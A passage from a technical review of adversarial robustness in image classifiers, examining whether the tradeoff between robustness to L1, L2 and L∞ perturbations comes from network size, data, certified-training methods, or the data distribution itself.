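| L∞ specialist | 42.3 | 43.3 | 44.8 |
| Joint, multi steepest descent | 38.1 (4.2) | 39.2 (4.1) | 40.2 (4.6) |
| Joint, "avg" | 29.3 (13.0) | 30.4 (12.9) | 31.3 (13.5) |
| Joint, "max" | 25.4 (16.9) | 27.4 (15.9) | 30.4 (14.4) |

Every joint model improves with size, and so does the specialist. Increasing the number of weights more than a hundredfold narrows the joint model's shortfall against the specialist by 2.5 points for "max" and widens it slightly for the other two methods. The joint models' improvement alone therefore doesn't show that size steadily removes the tradeoff.

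This is evidence against a simple shortage of capacity as the cause, but it is not strong. The architectures differ in design as well as size, and some of the AutoAttack figures are inconsistent. The training set also stayed the same, so if data is the bottleneck, we would not expect larger networks to close the gap.

Croce and Hein's fine-tuning experiments also don't show a smaller loss of robustness in larger networks. Three epochs of joint fine-tuning lowered L∞ accuracy by 3.8 points in their 18-layer network and by 11.3 points in one of the largest networks. The two networks were originally trained differently, and the larger one had more robustness to lose. But its loss was also larger as a share of its original accuracy, at about 17% compared with 8%.

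The design of a network can matter more than its size. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) changed the first stage of two kinds of network. The usual first stage shrinks the image sharply in a single layer, while theirs shrinks it over several convolutional layers. They trained all the networks against L∞ noise only.

| ImageNet network (accuracy, %) | Unperturbed | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
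|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ConvNeXt, usual first stage | 72.4 | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
| Small ConvNeXt, new first stage | 72.7 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |
| Small vision transformer, usual first stage | 69.2 | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
| Small vision transformer, new first stage | 72.5 | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |

In ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the new first stage raised L∞ accuracy by less than a point but L2 and L1 accuracy by about ten points each. An L∞ specialist's weakness against L1 noise therefore depends partly on its architecture, not only on its L∞ robustness. However, the comparison concerns transfer and doesn't show whether the new first stage would narrow the gap between a joint model and specialists that also used it.

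### More training data

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) made the largest increase in data, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They trained vision transformers with up to a billion weights on more than a billion images, using L∞ noise of up to 4/255. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training on small images with one- or two-step attacks, then added a short stage on full-sized images with three-step attacks. Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so the networks learned to match each attacked image with its caption.

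Their results suggest that size and data have to grow together. On ImageNet's 1.3 million images, moving from a base-sized to a large transformer raised L∞ accuracy from 53.0% to 55.0%, but the largest transformer reached only 54.8%. Adding a dataset of 13 million images raised the large transformer's accuracy to 56.1% with no additional training steps. With longer training on this data, the largest transformer reached 60.5% and the large one 58.3%. The largest transformer was therefore more accurate than the large one only when it had more images, as one would expect if data were the bottleneck.

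These comparisons cover only L∞ noise. Wang and colleagues also report their largest networks' accuracy against two types of noise not used in training, L2 with a budget of 2 and L1 with a budget of 75. The table compares these networks with a large ConvNeXt from Singh and colleagues, tested on images of two sizes.

| ImageNet network, trained on L∞ noise (robust accuracy, %) | L∞ | L2 | L1 | L∞ minus L1 |
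|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ConvNeXt, 224-pixel images | 57.7 | 47.0 | 22.2 | 35.5 |
| Large ConvNeXt, 336-pixel images | 59.4 | 56.2 | 33.8 | 25.6 |
| ViT-H, over a billion training images | 69.8 | 69.8 | 46.0 | 23.8 |
| ViT-g, over a billion training images | 71.0 | 70.4 | 46.7 | 24.3 |

L1 accuracy more than doubles compared with the first row, but nearly half of that gain appears in the second row, which involves no additional training data. A 336-pixel image has 2.25 times as many values as a 224-pixel one, so a fixed L1 or L2 budget allows a smaller average change per value. A smooth perturbation with an L1 norm of 75 on the larger image has a norm of only about 33 on the smaller one. Its L∞ norm doesn't change with resolution in this way.

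The giant transformers finished their training on 336-pixel images, so the second row is the fairer baseline. From that row to ViT-g, accuracy rises by 11.6 points against L∞ noise, 14.2 against L2 and 12.9 against L1. The difference between L∞ and L1 accuracy shrinks by only 1.3 points. ViT-H and ViT-g used the same data and schedule. From ViT-H to the larger ViT-g, accuracy rises slightly more against L∞ noise than against L2 or L1, but these differences are within sampling error on 5,000 test images.

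Scale therefore improves robustness to perturbations the network never trained on, by about as much as it improves robustness to L∞ noise. That counts against the idea that greater L∞ robustness must reduce L1 robustness. It is not evidence about the shortfall of joint models, because Wang and colleagues trained neither L1 specialists nor joint models at this scale. An L1 specialist trained on a billion images might have far more than 46.7% accuracy against L1 noise.

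CIFAR-10 has a small training set, and researchers have added 50 million images to it to reach record L∞ robustness. Jiang and Singh observe that most networks built with larger architectures, data augmentation and synthetic images are still robust to only one perturbation type. Those networks were trained against a single type, so this shows that extra data doesn't make robustness transfer fully to other types, but not whether extra data helps a network trained against several.

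The amount of data may also matter less than its quality. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 networks whose training sets range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. On a version of ImageNet with blur, fog and other corruptions, the average failure rate is 26.2%. Four networks trained on 22 billion images average 27.6%, while four trained on 142 million average 17.2%. The two groups also used different training methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of data, but it does show that more images don't guarantee more robustness.

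None of these studies varies the amount of data while comparing joint models with specialists at fixed budgets. The 50 million extra CIFAR-10 images would allow this experiment. A researcher could train L∞ and L1 specialists and a joint model on the original 50,000 images, then on one million and on 50 million, with the same network and number of training steps. If the joint model falls short of the specialists because it generalises poorly from too few images, the gap should shrink as the dataset grows. If the images themselves contain few useful features that survive both attacks, all three networks should improve but the gap should remain.

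## What certified training shows

A certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's prediction on a given image. Weak attacks therefore can't inflate certified accuracy, but this measure can understate robustness because the proof may fail even when no perturbation within the budget would change the prediction.

A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. So if a joint model's accuracy under attack is lower than a specialist's certified accuracy, the joint model is definitely less robust on the images tested, even if the attacks are weak or the certificates are loose.

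### Why certificates understate robustness

Exact verification is feasible only for small networks, so most certificates use bounds that are quicker to compute. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes the lowest and highest values each unit could take and passes these ranges from layer to layer. It loses precision because it treats the units as if they varied independently.

A ReLU network can compute the larger of two numbers as

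max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

A ReLU network can compute the larger of x and y as y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, so does the result. The interval method bounds each term separately by 1, so its bound on the sum is 2, even though the two terms can't both be 1. A tighter method, which bounds each ReLU with straight lines, lowers the bound to 1.5. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, prove that no finite ReLU network for this function gets exact bounds from any method that treats units one at a time. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) shows that methods that treat the units of a layer together can also fail to give exact bounds.

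These theorems don't limit how high certified accuracy can be. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, for any continuous function, some network can approximate it with interval bounds as precise as desired, but training may not find that network. Certified training usually minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and networks trained this way lose a lot of ordinary accuracy.

### Pushing boundaries away in two norms

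Croce and Hein designed a training penalty, MMR-Universal, that makes a ReLU network easier to certify against L1, L2 and L∞ noise together. Such a network is affine within a flat-sided region around each image. The dual-norm formula therefore gives the image's distance to each edge of that region and to each decision boundary, treating the boundary as a flat surface that continues beyond the region. If the nearest decision boundary is closer than every edge, its distance is the exact size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. Otherwise, the distance to the nearest edge is a safe radius, since the answer can't change before the perturbation leaves the region.

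The penalty compares each distance D with a target γ, using h(D/γ) = max(0, 1 − D/γ). With a target of 1, a boundary at a distance of 0.25 contributes 0.75, and one further away than 1 contributes nothing. The full penalty is

average over the k nearest edges of [ λ1 · h(D1/γ1) + λ∞ · h(D∞/γ∞) ]
\+ the same average over all decision boundaries

where D1 and D∞ are the L1 and L∞ distances and the λ values set the weight of each norm. If the network misclassifies an image, the distance to at least one decision boundary is negative and the penalty grows. During training, k falls from 20% to 5% of the number of hidden units. Considering many edges enlarges the regions faster and also helps standard verification methods, which work best when few units switch on or off within the budget.

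The penalty needs no L2 term, because the convex hull of the L1 and L∞ balls already guarantees some L2 robustness. The penalty also uses no attacks, so gradient masking can't distort the training.

### Certified and attacked accuracy on four datasets

Croce and Hein tested MMR-Universal on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. They used small budgets, with ε∞ = 0.1, ε2 = 0.3 and ε1 = 1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and ε∞ = 2/255, ε2 = 0.1 and ε1 = 2 on CIFAR-10. The network had only two convolutional layers and one hidden layer of 100 units. The table gives union accuracy on 1,000 test images per dataset.

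| Union accuracy, % | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMR-Universal, certified | 79.2 | 47.1 | 47.6 | 35.4 |
| MMR-Universal, attacked | 87.6 | 56.5 | 48.4 | 36.2 |
| Best single-norm model, certified | 0.1 | 13.2 | 19.1 | 2.0 |
| Joint adversarial training, certified | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Joint adversarial training, attacked | 95.1 | 70.4 | 54.8 | 42.9 |

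MMR-Universal has much higher certified accuracy than joint adversarial training, but joint adversarial training has higher accuracy under attack on every dataset. Part of this difference is probably because making a network easy to certify lowers its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the MMR-Universal network classifies only 53.0% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 64.6% for joint adversarial training.

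Certificates for one norm transferred poorly to others. For every MNIST and Fashion-MNIST model trained for certified L∞ robustness, the verifier could prove robustness to L2 noise on fewer than 1% of images. The models may still have been robust to L2 noise. One of the MNIST models had 95.6% certified accuracy against L∞ noise, and L2 attacks caused errors on only 2.8% of images. Its true accuracy under L2 noise could be anywhere from 0% to 97.2%.

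Croce and Hein combined the L1 version of their penalty with L∞ adversarial training on MNIST. The network had 90.6% union accuracy under attack and 84.3% certified accuracy against L1 noise, but the adversarial training didn't give it any certified accuracy against L∞ noise.

On traffic signs, certificates guarantee MMR-Universal at least 47.6% union accuracy, while attacks reduce every single-norm model to at most 42.4%, so MMR-Universal is certain to be more robust on this measure. This proves that the single-norm models' robustness doesn't fully transfer to other norms, but it doesn't show how much performance is lost by training for all the norms jointly.

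### What the joint models lose

We can measure that cost by comparing MMR-Universal with the L∞ and L2 specialists, each on its own norm. The table gives MMR-Universal's shortfall in robust accuracy, averaged over those two norms. The low end of each range is the specialists' certified accuracy minus MMR-Universal's accuracy under attack, and the high end is the specialists' accuracy under attack minus MMR-Universal's certified accuracy. A negative number means that MMR-Universal is better.

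| Shortfall (points) | Specialists with the same kind of penalty | Best certified specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −0.9 to 5.1 | 4.2 to 8.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.5 to 11.9 | 8.6 to 19.2 |
| Traffic signs | −2.5 to −2.1 | 5.5 to 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.8 to 4.7 | 9.2 to 13.1 |

On all four datasets, the right-hand column shows a shortfall that better attacks or tighter certificates can't remove, so a tradeoff between these trained networks remains even when robustness is proved.

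Much of the joint model's shortfall against the best specialists comes from the training method. Most of those specialists used a different certified training method, from Wong and Kolter, or added adversarial training to Croce and Hein's penalty. Against specialists trained with only the single-norm version of that penalty, the joint model may have no shortfall on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On traffic signs, it is more robust than each specialist on that specialist's own norm.

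The comparison leaves out L1 noise because Croce and Hein trained no L1 specialists on three of the datasets. It therefore can't show the full loss of robustness from combining L1 with L∞, the pair that conflicts most at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets. The L∞ scores show part of it, since the joint model also had to learn L1 robustness. On CIFAR-10, the joint model's accuracy against L∞ noise is 36.2%, with the attack and the certificate giving the same figure. Accuracy is between 39.0% and 42.3% for the specialist trained with the same kind of penalty, and between 52.0% and 53.4% for the best certified specialist. Adding the L1 terms thus coincides with a loss of 3 to 6 points, and the choice of training method accounts for another 10 to 14.

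### MNIST with better methods

Later work has almost eliminated the shortfall on MNIST at these small budgets. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Universal Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, introduced a set of methods called CURE. Its simplest versions train on the certified losses for different norms together, on the larger loss, or on a random choice between them. CURE then adds two ideas that resemble parts of RAMP:

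- Bound alignment encourages the network's certified output bounds to agree across norms, so that an image with a certificate for one norm is more likely to get one for another.
- Gradient projection adds the useful part of the weight changes from ordinary training to those from certified training.

CURE can train a network from scratch or fine-tune one that already has certificates for a single norm. Jiang and colleagues call it the first framework for multi-norm certified training, although MMR-Universal provided certificates for the same three norms five years earlier.

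On MNIST, with ε∞ = 0.1, ε2 = 0.5 and ε1 = 1, CURE reached a certified union accuracy of 97.5%. MMR-Universal reached 79.2% with a smaller L2 budget. CURE's union accuracy is also higher than the 96.4% certified accuracy of Croce and Hein's best L∞ specialist against L∞ noise alone.

Since no specialist can exceed 100%, this result means the joint model can be at most 2.5 points less robust to any of the three noise types than the best possible specialist. None of the three balls contains another at these budgets, so robustness to one noise type doesn't guarantee robustness to another. The result doesn't extend to the usual MNIST budgets of 0.3, 2 and 10, where the joint models tested with attacks were still far less robust than the specialists.

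A much simpler classifier had already suggested that better certified scores than MMR-Universal's were possible on MNIST. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) learned 4,000 reference images, or prototypes, and gave each input the label of the closest one in L2 distance. The boundary between any two prototypes is flat, so they could calculate the smallest harmful perturbation exactly in all three norms, in roughly a second per image.

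At Croce and Hein's budgets, the prototype classifier has a union accuracy of exactly 85.8%, without training for multiple norms. Its accuracy is 96.2% against L1 noise, 95.6% against L2 and 85.8% against L∞. Since the union accuracy equals the L∞ accuracy, every image that withstands L∞ noise also withstands the other two types, as the no-tradeoff reference for union accuracy assumes. The classifier's union accuracy is not clearly better than that of MMR-Universal, whose true figure could be as high as 87.6%.

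CURE's gain could come from its deeper network, its newer training method or α,β-CROWN, a stronger verifier that splits hard cases into easier ones. Its certificates are imperfect because it approximates L2 perturbations with boxes and gets looser bounds for L1 noise, and its training lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Jiang and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Robustness still transfers weakly to perturbations outside the norms used in training. The version published as *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 robustness of 6.8% against geometric changes and 16.0% against altered patches.

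### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing produces certificates for networks too large for these verifiers. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ leaves the answer unchanged with probability p, the answer is safe against L2 perturbations up to

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, this radius is 0.64. The guarantee is probabilistic because p comes from a finite sample of noisy copies.

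*Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues, 2023) combines Gaussian noise, which suits L2 certificates, with uniform noise, which suits L1. The method classifies each image under each kind of noise. If the two predictions agree, it uses the larger certified radius in each norm, and if they differ, it abstains. On CIFAR-10, adding uniform noise at test time raised the average certified L1 radius from 0.742 to 0.783 and left the L2 radius at 0.742.

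This result tests the conflict only slightly, although it looks like joint robustness without a tradeoff. An L2 ball of radius 0.742 contains the whole L1 ball of the same radius, so most of the L1 guarantee follows from the L2 one. The larger L1 ball extends beyond the L2 ball only near its own corners. Taking the larger radius also means that the certificate rules out wrong answers but not abstentions. Within that radius, one kind of noise still gives the original answer, but the other may give a different one and make the classifier abstain.

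Smoothing is a particularly poor guide to L∞ robustness. Yang, Duan and colleagues prove in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) that certificates based only on how often each label appears under noise can't cover L∞ perturbations much larger than about 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. This limit shrinks as images get larger, even if the network's real robustness doesn't. A joint smoothed classifier could therefore have weak L∞ certificates because of the proof technique alone.

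### Loose bounds and small networks

Loose certificates contribute more on some datasets than others. For MMR-Universal, the gap between certified and attacked union accuracy is 8.4 points on MNIST and 9.4 on Fashion-MNIST, but only 0.8 on traffic signs and CIFAR-10. The MNIST gap comes from the L1 bounds, since L1 attacks succeed on 6.4% of images but the verifier fails to certify 20.8%. Croce and Hein could use an exact method for L∞ noise, but the simplifications that make it fast enough don't work well for the other norms.

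Tighter certificates could raise MMR-Universal's union accuracy by at most 0.8 points on CIFAR-10. They might still help indirectly by letting training produce networks that are robust but hard to certify with current methods.

The certified scores understate the effect of network size. Croce and Hein also trained MMR-Universal on a larger network and reported no significant improvement. On CIFAR-10, certified union accuracy fell from 35.4% to 30.1%, but they didn't run the computationally intensive exact L∞ verification on the larger network. Union accuracy under attack rose from 36.2% to 42.9%. Certified L2 accuracy rose from 46.4% to 51.1%, slightly above the best L2 specialist's 50.7%, although that specialist was a different and probably smaller network.

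Against L∞ noise, the larger joint model has at most 42.9% accuracy, still 9.1 points below the 52.0% certified accuracy of the best L∞ specialist. Loose certificates can't explain this gap, and limited capacity probably doesn't either. The training method is still a plausible explanation, since the specialist trained with the same kind of penalty has at most 42.3% accuracy.

Even the best specialists in these comparisons may be too weak as baselines. *CTBENCH* (2024) retrained single-norm certified methods with careful tuning and a common verification procedure. Almost all of them beat their published results, and the advantage of newer methods over older ones shrank. Separating the loss caused by adding a second norm from these other effects would require using the same tuning, network and verifier for the joint model and for specialists in all three norms, at perturbation budgets where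 the joint model is not already close to 100%.

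## Whether a jointly robust classifier exists for real images

Attacks and certificates evaluate only trained networks, so neither can rule out a better one. Whether a better one exists depends on the images and the budgets. Suppose an attacker can use L∞ noise on images of one class and L1 noise on images of another to produce the same pictures. A classifier can give each of those pictures only one label, so some loss of robustness is unavoidable.

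### A test for two images

Let x and x′ be images from different classes. The attacker adds L∞ noise to x and L1 noise to x′ and tries to make them identical. The L∞ noise can close a gap of up to ε∞ in every value at once, and the L1 noise must close whatever remains. The two images can therefore meet exactly when

Σ max( |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| − ε∞, 0 ) ≤ ε1

where the sum runs over all the values i. The meeting point lies between x and x′ in every value, so it is a valid image. The condition stays the same if the attacker swaps the two types of noise, which gives a second meeting point. At each meeting point, the classifier must fail on one of the two images. It therefore fails in at least two of the four combinations of image and noise type, and its average robust accuracy on the pair is at most 50%.

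For example, suppose two images differ by 0.5 in one value and by 0.1 in ten others, with budgets of ε∞ = 0.1 and ε1 = 0.4. L∞ noise on one image closes the ten small gaps and narrows the large one to 0.4, which L1 noise on the other image then closes. The images could not meet if the attacker used the same type of noise on both. L∞ noise would close at most 0.2 of the 0.5 gap, and L1 noise would close at most 0.8 of the total difference of 1.5. A classifier can therefore be fully robust to either type alone on these images, but not to both.

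### How far apart the classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. Their datasets included SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a version of ImageNet restricted to some of its classes. The table compares the smallest distances with twice the L∞ budget they considered typical, leaving out a few duplicate or very noisy images.

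| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Twice the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.200 |

Adding L∞ noise to two images can make them identical only if the L∞ distance between them is at most twice the noise budget, and every distance in the table is larger than that.

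The test for mixed noise also needs L1 distances. Among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, Risse and colleagues found that the closest two from different classes were 130.8 apart in L1. At the usual budget of 8/255, L∞ noise can close at most 3,072 × 8/255 = 96.4 of this distance. At least 34.4 remains, nearly three times the L1 budget of 12. At Tramèr and Boneh's smaller budgets, at least 82.6 remains, and the L1 budget is 7.8. Similar calculations with the L2 distances show that no other combination of L1, L2 and L∞ noise at the usual budgets can turn two images from different classes into the same image. A classifier could therefore reach 100% union accuracy on these 10,000 images by giving every perturbed image the label of the image it came from.

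MNIST is different at its usual budgets of ε1 = 10 and ε2 = 2. Risse and colleagues found that the smallest distances between classes are 19.2 in L1 and 3.03 in L2, less than twice the budget in each case. Either L1 or L2 noise alone can therefore turn two digits of different classes into the same picture. Even a specialist can't be robust on every MNIST image at these budgets, although the smallest distance doesn't show how many images this affects.

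### The argument from separation

Yang and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists whenever images of different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. An unperturbed image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. Noise of size r changes each of these distances by at most r, so no other class can become nearer than the correct one.

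They conclude that image classification has no inherent tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. The same reasoning extends to several perturbation types. If no pair of allowed perturbations can turn two images of different classes into the same image, a jointly robust classifier exists, and the remaining problem is to learn it.

Their experiments suggest that learning is a problem. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had about 93% accuracy against L∞ noise on its training images but 43.5% on test images. With the TRADES method, adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy from 42.7 to 26.5 points and raised test accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3%.

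However, existence on a finite set of images is a weak requirement. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) proves that a two-layer network can be perfectly robust to L∞ noise on any separated dataset, with a number of units proportional to the number of images. Each unit measures an L∞ distance, so the network can memorise the images without learning anything that helps on new ones.

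Yang and colleagues' theorem requires separation for every image that could occur, but they acknowledge they measured only samples. They argue that images very close to another class must be rare, because none turned up in the test sets. However, the smallest distance between classes in a sample tends to fall as the sample grows. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.27 among 10,000 images and 0.21 among the 50,000 training images.

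### Well-separated samples without a robust classifier

The artificial distribution of Tramèr and Boneh shows that this inference can fail. With 10,000 weak coordinates and budgets of ε∞ = 0.04 and ε1 = 2, no classifier has an average robust accuracy above 50%. Yet inputs from opposite classes are far apart. If one input is drawn at random from each class, their difference in each weak coordinate has a mean of 0.04 and a variance of 2, so its absolute value averages 1.13. The two inputs are therefore about 11,300 apart in L1. In a sample of 50,000, the closest pair from opposite classes would almost certainly be more than 10,000 apart.

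By the pairwise test, this sample looks much better separated than CIFAR-10. Even after L∞ noise brings a typical pair as close together as it can, the two are still about 10,900 apart, over 5,000 times the L1 budget. For the closest CIFAR-10 images, the measured distances guarantee only that this ratio is at least about 2.9.

The sample is misleading because it doesn't contain the pairs that cause the conflict. Reversing the strong coordinate of any class +1 input and subtracting 0.04 from each weak one gives a partner that is exactly as likely in class −1 as the original is in class +1. The two are 402 apart in L1. L∞ noise closes every weak gap and 0.04 of the strong one, which leaves 1.96, just within the L1 budget. Every input has such a partner, but with 10,000 independent noisy coordinates, a sample of any practical size will almost never contain both.

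Yang and colleagues point out that this kind of distribution is not separated, since the normal distributions of its two classes overlap. Their theorem therefore doesn't apply to it. But nobody could have found the overlap by measuring distances in a sample, and such measurements are our only evidence that classes of photographs are separated.

The same thing can happen with one norm. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) proves that, for two equally common Gaussian classes with the same noise in every direction, no classifier exceeds 50% accuracy under attack once the L2 budget reaches half the distance between the class means. If inputs have 3,072 coordinates of variance 1 and the means are 2 apart, a budget of 1 is enough, even though random inputs from the two classes are about 78 apart.

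### What would settle the question

What matters is how much of one class an attacker can match with the other. Suppose we pair inputs of two equally common classes, using each input once, so that as many pairs as possible can meet under the allowed perturbations. Let m be the largest possible share of pairs that can meet. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that

best possible robust accuracy = 1 − m/2

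No classifier can exceed this limit, because every classifier fails on at least one input in each pair that meets. The harder part of the theorem is showing that some classifier reaches the limit.

The theorem covers general perturbation sets, including the union of several norm balls, so it gives the best possible union accuracy. It also gives the best possible average robust accuracy if we count each image once for each perturbation type, treating a cat under L∞ noise and the same cat under L1 noise as separate inputs. On the artificial distribution, every input under L∞ noise can meet its partner under L1 noise, so m is 1 and the limit is 50%. If only a tenth of the inputs could meet their partners, the limit would be 95%. The tradeoff is inherent at given budgets exactly when the limit on average robust accuracy is below the average accuracy of the best possible specialists.

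For real images, researchers can calculate m only on samples. Bhagoji and colleagues did so for L2 noise, using 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The limit fell to chance at a much larger budget for CIFAR-10 than for the other two, which suggests that its classes are further apart. But a limit calculated from a sample is too high on average, because some classifier may fit the sample better than any classifier fits the whole population. Finding many pairs that meet is therefore evidence of a conflict, but finding none is only weak evidence against one.

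A generative model of images might allow a better test. A researcher could take a picture of a cat and search the model's output, rather than a fixed sample, for a picture of a horse close enough that the allowed perturbations could make the two identical. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, they would have to be within about 108 of each other in L1, closer than any pair that Risse and colleagues found. The researcher would also need to estimate how common such pairs are, because rare ones would hardly lower the limit on joint robust accuracy.

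### The argument from human vision

People classify photographs correctly despite faint noise, which is a reason to expect few such pairs. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, start from this observation and ask what it implies about natural images. They prove that a classifier with an error of at most δ against L2 noise of size ε can exist only if the data are highly concentrated. At least one class must have a probability of 1 − δ or more in a region whose volume is at most

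C · e^(−nε)

where n is the number of input values and C is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class. The images that it labels robustly must lie at least ε inside this volume, and in high dimensions the interior of a region is a tiny part of the whole.

Pal and colleagues also require the classes to be separated, since two classes could be concentrated in the same place. If each class has a probability of at least 1 − δ in its own region and at most γ within 2ε of the other classes' regions, then a classifier with a robust error of at most δ + γ exists. Unlike the smallest distance in a sample, this condition describes the whole population and allows for a few exceptions. For joint robustness to L∞ and L1 noise, the pairwise test could replace the 2ε distance.

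*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) reaches the opposite conclusion by considering all possible images. It proves that most images in a class are much closer to some image outside the class than two random images typically are to each other. But almost every possible image looks like random static, so the result has little bearing on photographs. A related explanation is that, in some distributions, a small perturbation can move almost any input into any region of moderate probability. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) tests this explanation on samples of real images and concludes that it isn't the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

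Direct evidence about people is limited. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with 73.7% accuracy against L∞ noise of 8/255. Three members of the research team then labelled the 2,629 attacked images the network had misclassified. They got about 64% right on average, 25 points lower than on the unperturbed versions. Assuming they would also have recognised every attacked image the network got right, their overall accuracy would be about 90%.

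The labellers' accuracy is well above the network's, which supports the view that a much better classifier for L∞ noise exists. But the study used only three labellers, and the attack targeted the network, so an attack designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further. The study also didn't test L1 noise, so it doesn't show that people are jointly robust at the usual budgets.

### Budgets that change the correct label

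The noise had changed what some of the pictures showed, so some of the people's errors were not really errors. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the 2,629 attacked images no longer fitted their original labels. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same class, which differed from the original label. A classifier that kept the original label on such images would score better on the benchmark but would ignore a real change in the picture.

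In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argue that this problem arises whenever a norm doesn't match human judgement. For a given image, let ε* be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its correct label. Because of the mismatch, some larger perturbations leave the label unchanged. Training with a perturbation budget below ε* doesn't protect against these larger harmless changes. If the budget is above ε*, a robust classifier must misclassify at least one image whose label has changed.

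The test on MNIST used an attack that moves a digit towards a similar digit of another class. Forty people labelled the results, and a label counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new one. The automated attack changed 21% of labels at ε∞ = 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. When one of the researchers edited digits by hand, the figures were 26% and 88%.

One network had a certified accuracy of 87% at ε∞ = 0.4. On the automated examples at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the people's only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, the match was 12%. The certificate was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even where the perturbation had made that label wrong.

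Such a network can still score well because MNIST contains features that are more robust than they should be. One example from Tramèr and colleagues is the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and survives noise of 0.4 but isn't what makes a digit an 8. Lowering the budget reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since they also found that networks trained at L∞ budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did on digits whose labels had changed.

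Distances between classes can also make this limit look higher than it is. The closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are 54/255 apart in L∞, so by the separation argument a budget of almost 27/255 should be safe. But Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that noise of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, and Bartoldson and colleagues found changed or ambiguous images at only 8/255. If two images of different classes can be perturbed into the same image only at budgets this large, the problem may be the size of the budgets rather than a conflict between two kinds of robustness.

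At some common budgets, perturbations can change an image's true label, so 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target. This doesn't directly explain why joint models fall short of specialists, because both are tested on the same images.

### Three meanings of "fundamental"

Researchers who call the tradeoff fundamental may mean that no jointly robust classifier exists, that nobody could learn one from a feasible amount of data, or that current training methods don't produce one.

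Whether a jointly robust classifier exists depends only on the data distribution and the perturbation budgets. Tramèr and Boneh proved that none exists for the artificial distribution. On MNIST at small budgets, the certified joint model of Jiang and colleagues shows that any unavoidable loss is at most 2.5 points for each noise type. The question is still open for CIFAR-10 at the usual budgets. The CIFAR-10 samples show no conflict, but this doesn't settle the question, because samples from the artificial distribution wouldn't show one either.

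A jointly robust classifier may also exist but require too much data to learn. For two Gaussian classes whose mean the learner doesn't know, Bhagoji and colleagues derive the lowest robust error that any learning method can achieve with a given number of examples. In the low-noise case that earlier researchers studied, the number of examples needed for L∞ robustness grows roughly in proportion to ε∞²·d, so doubling ε∞ requires about four times as much data. The formula for the lowest error holds for any convex, symmetric perturbation set, so it applies to the affine attacker, who mixes L∞ and L1 noise, but not directly to the union attacker.

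Finally, a jointly robust classifier may exist and be learnable in principle, but not with present methods. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found that the best perturbation budget for training on CIFAR-10 was less than a fifth of the one that class separation suggested, so training falls far short of what the distances seem to allow. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that, with one family of training methods as of 2024, matching human accuracy against L∞ noise would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips. If L∞ robustness alone takes that much computation, then it is only weak evidence against a better joint classifier that much smaller joint models fail to match specialists.
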